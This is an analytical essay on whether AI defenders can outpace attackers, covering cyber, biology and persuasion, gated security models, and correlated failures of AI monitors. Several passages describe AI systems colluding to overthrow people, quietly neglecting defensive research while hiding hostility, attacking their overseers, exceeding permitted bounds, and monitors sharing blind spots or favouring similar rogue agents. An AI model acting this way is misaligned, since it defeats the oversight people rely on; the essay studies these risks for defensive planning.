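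The models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and AISI's results in another domain show how much can change in eight months. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training, like some members of Aum Shinrikyo, who might need help with only one or two steps.

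The trial measures part of the attack and Buterin's estimate concerns the defense, so combining them can't show which side has the advantage. The same is true of Glasswing and Zero Energy. If AI has given beginners little practical help so far, defenders have had more time to install filters and sensors, though they may not have used it.

### A personal AI against a persuader

An AI might also defeat people by convincing them that they need no defense. Buterin has two ideas for preventing this. One is a less uniform flow of information, in which no single platform reaches everybody. He thinks this is already happening as people scatter from the large social networks. The other is the personal AI, which would help its owner see through manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less capable AI.

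He admits that getting everyone to use such a helper in a few years would be very hard. He would settle for politicians, civil servants and key company staff having one, since they make the decisions that matter most in a short crisis. Many of the people he knows in these roles already consult several AI systems.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The participants faced the AI alone, which is the situation Buterin wants to avoid. A study of his proposal would have to give some people a helper while an AI tried to persuade them, then compare how many changed their minds with and without one.

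Some evidence suggests that AI can help people resist deception, which is a narrower problem than resisting persuasion. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank taking part in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is one case, reported by the company that makes the model, and it involved a fact that could be checked, whether the customer had really ordered the transfer. An AI helper would have much less to flag if a persuader used only true, carefully selected statements. It could point out what the persuader had omitted, but then it would also be trying to persuade its owner.

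Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that anyone could build the helper. In the scenario's bad ending, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading company's main rival, which is Chinese, has misaligned AI too. US leaders wouldn't trust a helper made by that rival anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right not to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote that people had hoped gradual progress would keep defensive AI ahead. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of delusions caused by AI chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

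Yudkowsky's question is fair to ask of anyone who assumes that defenses will appear on time, but Buterin doesn't assume that. He thinks scams create a natural market for helpers, and the bank's experience supports this. But there is no similar market for a program that tells people their favorite politician is misleading them.

### An opponent with a larger army

Kokotajlo's main reply is that even if all of Buterin's defenses worked, they wouldn't defeat an AI that had come to control the world's largest economies. He argues that good defenses might well prevent a single, sudden strike that kills everyone, but they wouldn't win the war that followed. Even if France's power grid were impossible to hack, France would still have to beat an enormous force of robots and drones built in both the United States and China.

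He makes a related point about "armoring the sheep". Societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armor, because that would be impractical. He prefers armor where it works, but thinks that with superintelligence, the most powerful systems at any given time have to be aligned.

Buterin's condition about independent security forces is meant to answer the argument about France, since an AI can't send an army it doesn't control. Lukas Finnveden, who raised this in the discussion, didn't find it very reassuring because he thought police forces with AI would be no match for a national military with AI. A government could instead buy its military AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded everything. But if all those systems were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains. Kokotajlo doubted that the US government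 in his scenario would accept the delay, since it would already believe its AI was aligned and would be racing China.

Tom Davidson, another participant, asked why misaligned AIs would make a deal with each other instead of with people. If even one sided with humanity, it could expose the others. People also have courts and contracts, which could make their promises more believable than those of an AI that is planning to break the law. An AI that cared little about having more beyond a certain point might accept a modest payment. Finnveden agreed that offering deals was worthwhile but didn't think it would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted that people would offer enough, and he thought that once AIs were capable enough, people couldn't judge which ones to believe. Thane Ruthenis argued that people couldn't enforce any agreement with a superintelligent AI, which would break it once people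 were no longer useful.

Ruthenis's objection is serious if the AI is far more capable than everyone else, and Davidson's argument is more convincing if several systems are evenly matched. This is why Buterin's condition that nobody gets very far ahead matters. Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. Davidson disagreed because building factories and robots on that scale would take years. They also disagreed about whether people could catch an AI that deliberately neglected defensive research. Davidson suggested comparing its best ideas with those of human experts. Kokotajlo expected it to fund many showy projects, leave out the few that would stop it, and never give people enough proof to agree that it was hostile.

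Kokotajlo conceded more than his reply about France suggests. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, that there is more room for defenses if powerful AI arrives later, that opposing open models becomes riskier if defense is possible, and that building one dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan. He wants governments to regulate AI development together.

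His reply also applies only to an adversary like the AI in the scenario, which controls two superpowers and could still win after losing local fights over a power grid, a hospital or a city's air. A terrorist with a misused agent has no army of drones, so protecting those targets could defeat the attack. Local defenses are therefore much more valuable against the attackers that exist in 2026 than against the AI in the scenario.

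The table compares the three domains and how firm the evidence is in each.

| Domain | How defenders could win | How attackers could win | What people have measured | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Developers find bugs before release and expose less code | Old software stays in use, and fixes arrive slowly | Flaws found and fixed in real programs; successful attacks on simulated networks | Fairly firm on each side alone; weak on how they would fare against each other |
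| Biology | Clean air, early testing and stronger immunity slow any airborne disease | A stealthy or very contagious pathogen reaches people the measures don't protect | One trial of beginners, using models from mid-2025 | Weak on attack; rough guesses on defense |
| Persuasion | A loyal personal AI and varied sources of information | A skilled AI persuades people who have no trustworthy helper | AI against expert human persuaders; one reported case of a bank stopping a fraud | Moderate on attack; almost none on defense |

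## How long defenders can keep the stronger models

Hospitals with old software and cities without air filters would be safer if attackers got dangerous AI later. Some people therefore take a middle position between diffusion and nonproliferation, in which capable models spread but defenders get the strongest ones first. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for computer security. It works only if defenders can make use of their models before attackers' models catch up.

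### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for a version of this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, she agrees that a single AI-aided terrorist attack could be catastrophic, but she doesn't think governments can indefinitely stop the spread of models that would help terrorists.

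Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which cover the best models at the time, and fixed-capability targets, which cover models with a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner hack the power grid. Frontier models need more computing power every year, so a government can watch a small number of enormous data centers. The cost of building a model with a fixed level of ability keeps falling, so the government has to watch more and more people, as Bernardi and colleagues also warned.

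Preventing terrorist misuse means controlling access to a fixed level of capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner still thinks governments should act. For a while after a capability first appears, only a few developers have it, and everyone else can see what attackers will soon be able to do. She calls this period the adaptation buffer. Defenders could use it to build better security software with the newest models, but much of the preparation she lists doesn't involve AI, such as training utility companies, planning how to recover from a huge cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

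Companies can lengthen a buffer by waiting before they publish the weights of models that match the frontier, and Toner supports limited delays. Researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders start earlier. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had recently said its models were on the cusp of helping beginners create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

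Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to restrict access indefinitely. Toner's argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than people.

A buffer helps only if it lasts longer than defenders need, and Toner concedes that it may not. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The buffer also depends on the strongest models staying where their developers put them, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face did not stay there.

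### Who gets the strongest models

Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, plus about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). In June the project added about 150 more organizations from 15 countries, in industries such as power, health care and communications. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't easily tell which hospitals or power companies still lack access.

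Anthropic has since begun selling the same underlying model in two versions. Paying customers can use Claude Fable, which passes sensitive requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and only vetted organizations can use it, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). The vetted defenders therefore have a model with much the same capabilities as the one available to everyone else, but they are allowed to use it for security work. They keep their advantage over a criminal with a Fable account only while Fable's guardrails hold.

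OpenAI's Daybreak program has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes some of the filters around its general models so that they can review code, analyze malware and respond to attacks. Daybreak Red gives specialists models that OpenAI has trained to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building an attack from several flaws.

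| Version | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers generally | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | 95.0% |

The test covers the kind of work Red is for, so Blue may still be a good tool for ordinary defense. But a Blue user who needs to check whether a flaw is exploitable gets almost no more help than the general public does.

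To join either tier, people have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models. Individual members also need a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

OpenAI's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, began rolling out in September and refuses some hacking requests. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Red customers, with the rest to follow over several weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical," the company's highest risk level. When OpenAI tested the models without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

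Both companies also give governments access, though governments don't always use it much. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, India's national cybersecurity agency has Mythos but runs only small experiments with it, because officials are wary of sending sensitive data to another company's servers. The same article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations." If so, Anthropic's vetting doesn't limit access to defenders.

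Governments can also take access away. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos in June, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. A ban like this shortens defenders' head start because attackers' models keep improving during the ban.

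### What defenders have done with them

Glasswing's partners have found far more flaws than anyone has fixed, particularly in open-source software. The results from Daybreak are newer and come mostly from OpenAI. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and 588 of those were new.

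It is unclear how many of the Linux flaws are now fixed. OpenAI said it had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched everything and a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. A prepared patch has no effect until maintainers accept it and users install it.

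Some smaller results are easier to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that all four have published fixes. Poland's computer emergency team found six in the software of MikroTik, which makes network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. Defenders went from finding flaws to getting them fixed in both cases, and to blocking attacks in MikroTik's, but there were only ten flaws and the researchers directed the AI closely.

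### How far behind the attackers are

Attackers who can't get into these programs can use open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

The gap depends a lot on the task. GLM-5.3, for example, came much closer to the best restricted models at writing an exploit for a single flaw than at completing multi-stage attacks. Defenders may therefore have almost no head start against an attacker who needs one working exploit, but a longer one against an attacker who has to cross a whole network.

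Defenders also lose part of the buffer while they wait for access. If attackers are four months behind and a company joins the program three months after a model appears, the company has one month left. GPT-6 Cyber arrived two months after OpenAI began releasing Astra, and many Red customers had to wait longer.

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, the buffer would eventually end because the cost of training a model with a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a model that could help make a biological weapon cost $1 billion to train, and its cost fell tenfold every two years, the rate that Mosaic claimed for GPT-3. It would cost $10 million after four years and $1 million after six. An effective ban on publication might keep it from a rich terrorist group for several years. That is far longer than the present lag, which is a good argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' narrower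 restrictions.

Using a model is often much cheaper than training one. TechCrunch put the cost of OpenAI's Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. A criminal gang could afford that if it had a comparable model.

### Is four months long enough?

The best recent figure for repairs comes from Anthropic, which said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This doesn't include the time users take to install the patch. It is probably also too low, because it covers only flaws that had already been patched. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then, and the other 455 may include the more difficult ones.

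Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw on the day the model arrives, and attackers get a comparable model 120 or 210 days later. In the table below, only the 14 days for writing the fix was measured. The 45 days for installing it is the time researchers customarily give users after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw. The other numbers are invented.

| Case | Check and report | Write the fix | Install it | Total | With a 120-day lag | With a 210-day lag |
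|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report | 30 days | 14 days | 45 days | 89 days | 31 days to spare | 121 days to spare |
| Report delayed by a backlog | 90 days | 14 days | 45 days | 149 days | 29 days late | 61 days to spare |
| Hospital that updates once a year | 30 days | 14 days | 365 days | 409 days | 289 days late | 199 days late |

Writing the fix is the smallest part of each total. Even if AI wrote every fix instantly, the second case would still be 15 days late with the shorter lag, and the hospital would still be late with either lag.

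The delay in the second case is realistic. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that others had patched before Anthropic reported them. The fixes are good news, but they also show that others could find these flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

Backlogs also grow when flaws come in faster than people can fix them. On November 2, open-source maintainers still had to fix 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported. At their pace in September and October, that would take more than three years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some fixes, but it would have to be much smaller to be cleared within seven months.

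Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. These flaws may also have been less serious or easier to fix than the open-source ones.

OpenAI's newest tools are meant to shorten several of the steps. Its agents investigate a reported flaw, prepare a fix and test whether it blocks the attack, and engineers review the fix before adding it to the program, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). The hospital in the table would still have to install the fix. Anthropic cautions that its own count of fixes doesn't show how many users have installed them.

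Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anthropic says that models like Mythos make flaws much quicker and cheaper to exploit, so users who are slow to update are in more danger than before. Its advice includes measures that don't depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs. Toner's plans for recovering from a large attack don't depend on this either.

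Short buffers are much less useful in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for Mozilla and other software makers to prepare for Mythos, but vaccines, stronger infrastructure and stockpiles take far longer. If a city needed five years to install better air filters in its public buildings, a four-month buffer would cover one-fifteenth of that time. Defenders would have to start years before the dangerous model existed, so Toner's second method, better forecasting, would help them more than early access to a model.

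### Defenders left outside

Restricting the strongest models to vetted defenders could also make other defenders worse off. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start but points out that large companies depend on open-source projects with no security budget. The volunteers who maintain these projects receive reports of flaws from companies that have the model, but don't get the model themselves. Once attackers have similar tools, they could also use a flaw in a volunteer's project to get into the companies that use it.

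Some security researchers who have access also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI's own figures support this complaint for work that involves testing real attacks. Letting everyone into Red would fix this, but each new member adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse.

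A provider can avoid part of this problem by giving defenders a model's findings without access to the model. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that checks open-source projects at their maintainers' request, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The maintainers don't need access to Mythos, but they have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that provide essential services. The program, which OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes as global, addresses the complaint that diffusion plans leave weak targets to defend themselves. The training and support may matter more than the access, because a small water utility that can't take its control system offline to install a fix won't be any safer if it learns about the flaw four months early.

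## When defender systems fail together

Organizations with early access to the strongest security models mostly get them from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. A water utility, a bank and a browser maker may therefore all rely on the same model, and an attack it misses at one will probably get past it at the other two. In a correlated failure, several defender systems fail together for a shared reason, and a hundred defenders can then provide no more protection than two. This is a problem for diffusion plans, which depend on defenders outnumbering attackers.

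### Three monitors that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose a company has three AI monitors on its network, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. An attack gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens once in a thousand attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a gap in their developer's training data. Then 1 percent of attacks (a tenth of 10 percent) get past all three monitors because of this shared cause. The rest of each monitor's misses are still independent, so all three also miss 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07 percent, by coincidence. In total, about 1.07 percent of attacks get through, over ten times as many as before. If an attacker makes 100 different attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10 percent to about 66 percent.

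This calculation comes from reliability engineering, where K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975 as the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, which is 0.1 in the example. If each of n monitors misses a fraction p of attacks, they all miss about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Adding monitors shrinks the second term but not the first, which doesn't depend on n. With these numbers, a thousand monitors would still miss 1 percent together, the same as two independent monitors. The table shows the effects of other changes.

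| Change to the three monitors | Attacks that get past everything |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
| Add a fourth copy | 1.01% |
| Halve each monitor's miss rate | 0.51% |
| Halve the share of misses with a common cause | 0.59% |
| Add an independent check that misses half of all attacks | 0.54% |

A fairly poor check that fails for its own reasons is better than any number of extra copies.

The model is crude. Rausand and Lundteigen note in their teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that it assumes every component fails whenever the common cause occurs, though in practice one of the three might survive. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to software in control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. Engineers often estimate beta from checklists, and the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors.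 A beta of 10 percent is at the high end of that range, but it may be far too low for AI models.

### Five shared causes

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, which is whatever goes wrong, and a coupling factor, which is what the components have in common that lets it affect them all. Defender systems could fail together in at least five ways:

1. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models make the same mistakes.
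2. An attacker finds one weakness that works against several models.
3. Many defenders depend on one supplier, which fails or sends out a faulty update.
4. The same rules make all the systems refuse a task.
5. Several systems share a misaligned goal, or cooperate with the attacker.

Researchers have mostly studied shared mistakes, because they can give many models the same questions and compare the answers.

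### Twenty-seven programs, written separately

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes predates language models and involved human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

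Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then they ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed any of the million tests, and the worst passed 99 percent of them.

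Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if they had failed independently. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all the ones they had examined involved students from both. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

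Using independent authors still helped a lot. On about 92 percent of the tests where any program failed, only one did, and the other 26 would have outvoted it. Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

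Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when the failure rates are extremely low. The same would be true of defender systems. A company that claims its monitors together miss only one attack in a million would need millions of realistic attacks to test that claim.

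### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, including 71 that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 that answered about 12,000 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for guessing.

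Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. But the rate was still around 40 percent for models of average accuracy that shared neither, so most of the agreement remained. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

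Models from different companies can be nearly the same, so buying several may add little variety. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

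This is a problem for a plan that gives everyone the best models, because their errors overlap most. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions, and the overlap may differ when models look for intruders.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Researchers often have several language models grade another model's work and take a vote. Such a panel is fairly similar to a group of monitors, since each model examines the same work and decides whether something is wrong with it.

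Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families of models, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 examples, and 100 people had labeled each one, so Kohli could treat the majority view as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the judges always err together. If k judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

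k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples. If they had voted independently, we would expect fewer than one such example. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, while nine unanimous independent judges would almost always have been right. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate overall, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single member. Some examples are hard for every judge, but this explained no more than about a third of the shortfall from independent voting on any dataset.

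Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same source of examples and found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes by this measure, about the same as nine judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten open-weight models was worth somewhat more, about 3.5 votes.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss an attack is then 0.01 + 0.09r. If r were 0.39, Kohli's figure, both would miss 4.5 percent of attacks, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a beta of about 0.4 in the beta-factor model, four times the value in the first example.

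### A weakness that works on several models

These calculations treat attacks as random, but an attacker can choose which attacks to try. If three monitors share a blind spot that covers 1 percent of possible attacks, a random attack has a 1 percent chance of falling into it. An attacker who finds the blind spot can send nearly every attack through it until somebody notices and fixes it.

Kim, Goel, Kohli and their colleagues used questions that weren't designed to fool a model, so their results don't show how often a trick that works on one model works on another. The 99.87 percent overlap between the Google and Writer models suggests that, for some pairs, a trick that works on one nearly always works on the other. The risk is probably greatest when the defenders use an open-weight model or a close relative of one, because attackers can practice on their own copy without alerting anybody.

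Sharing a model also has an advantage. When one company discovers a weakness in a hosted model that thousands of companies use, the provider can fix it for all of them at once. In Bono's model of attack and defense, sharing what defenders learn helps for the same reason. With ten different models, ten developers have to find and fix the problem separately. Companies with the same defenses therefore fail and recover together, which is acceptable if the damage is repairable but not if one attack could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

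### One faulty update

Defender systems can also fail together without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and watches for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed the Windows computers it reached. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million devices. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, even though they affected under 1 percent of all Windows devices by Microsoft's estimate, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports.

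The fault came from a feature that CrowdStrike had added to detect new kinds of attack, according to The Hacker News (2024). The company's checks on the update failed to catch it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but repairing the damage took much longer because many of the machines were stuck restarting. CrowdStrike reported in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the update.

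This failure was so severe because Falcon had deep access to customers' machines and could change quickly on all of them. Falcon isn't an AI agent, but an AI defender would probably need the same access and ability to change. An AI system that could disconnect servers might also do more damage by mistake than Falcon did by crashing.

Linux and macOS computers weren't affected because they don't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. This is the clearest real example of variety limiting a shared failure. A hospital that ran some of its essential systems on Linux could have kept those going, though it would have needed staff who could maintain both kinds of system.

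Releasing updates in stages is much cheaper. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of its customers' machines and waited an hour or two, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have waited that long for protection against new attacks. That delay seems worthwhile for most updates, but a fast-moving attack could force a supplier to choose between a rushed update and a late one.

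### Rules that every model follows

When two Anthropic models refused to read much of Hugging Face's attack log, adding another model with the same rules wouldn't have helped. A law or an industry standard could make models from different companies refuse the same work. The US government's ban on Mythos in June took the model away from all of its users at once.

Defenders can prepare for shared refusals more easily than for shared mistakes, because they can find most of the refusals in advance by giving their models the log of an old attack. They can then keep a model of their own in reserve, as Hugging Face advised.

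Differences in what models refuse can help both defenders and attackers. Defenders want at least one model that will read attack code for them, but if nine out of ten models refuse to help with a break-in, a criminal can use the tenth. One way for hosted models to read attack code for defenders without writing it for everyone else is for providers to check who the customer is, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their security programs.

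### Defenders on the attacker's side

All of the failures described so far could happen to defenders that are trying to do their job. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong: miscoordination, conflict, and collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want. In one of the paper's case studies, agents attacked the AI systems overseeing them without being prompted to.

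Collusion could begin in at least two ways. Copies of one model may all have the same hidden goal because they went through the same training, and they would then hardly need to communicate. Systems with different goals might also agree to help each other, which Davidson and Finnveden discussed in response to Buterin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also helped their peers, but they had not been assigned to guard anything.

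There is better evidence for a milder problem that needs no secret plan. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave a much smaller Qwen model a score of 71 percent and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41. If monitors behave like these judges, they may be too lenient toward rogue agents that run on similar models. The owners of those agents are also the most likely to use such monitors.

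Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a developer's models have a hidden goal that makes them ignore a certain kind of attack. If a company's three monitors all come from that developer, the chance that all three will let such an attack through is also 5 percent. If they come from three developers whose risks are independent, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. One monitor without the hidden goal is enough to raise the alarm, provided that people believe it.

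However, the chance that at least one of the three monitors is disloyal rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. This makes little difference if the worst a monitor can do is stay silent. It is a serious problem if each monitor can shut down servers or hand out passwords, because a single disloyal one could do the damage. Adding varied defenders is therefore safer when each has little power, but that also limits what they can do against a fast attacker. The developers' risks might not be independent either, since companies copy each other's training methods.

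### What variety buys

The most obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The table converts these figures, and Kohli's, into the chance that two monitors both miss an attack if each misses 10 percent of attacks.

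| Pair of monitors | Correlation of errors | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 10% |
| Same model, different training runs | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Different models, Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Different models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Independent | 0 | 1% |

A second model is clearly better than an exact copy, but even the better of the two figures for different models is three times the rate for independent monitors. Kohli's panel did no better than the two training runs of one model in the other study, though the tasks were different, so the correlations aren't strictly comparable. A defender also has to pay for a second contract, connect the second model to its systems, and decide what to do when the two models disagree.

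Choosing models for their differences may work better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent but improved its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They could do this because they knew the right answers, whereas a security team usually doesn't know which attacks it has missed.

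A weaker monitor is worth choosing over a second strong one only if its errors are quite different from the first monitor's. Suppose the first monitor misses 10 percent of attacks and the weaker one misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss only 2 percent of attacks. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.24, both miss about 4.9 percent, which is slightly more than for two strong monitors that each miss 10 percent and have a correlation of 0.39.

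Different training could reduce the overlap further, but nobody seems to know by how much. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's architecture may not be enough. They also found greater similarity in models that had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, so varying that stage may matter more. They note that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem.

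Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems until language models made it affordable enough for people to experiment with. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

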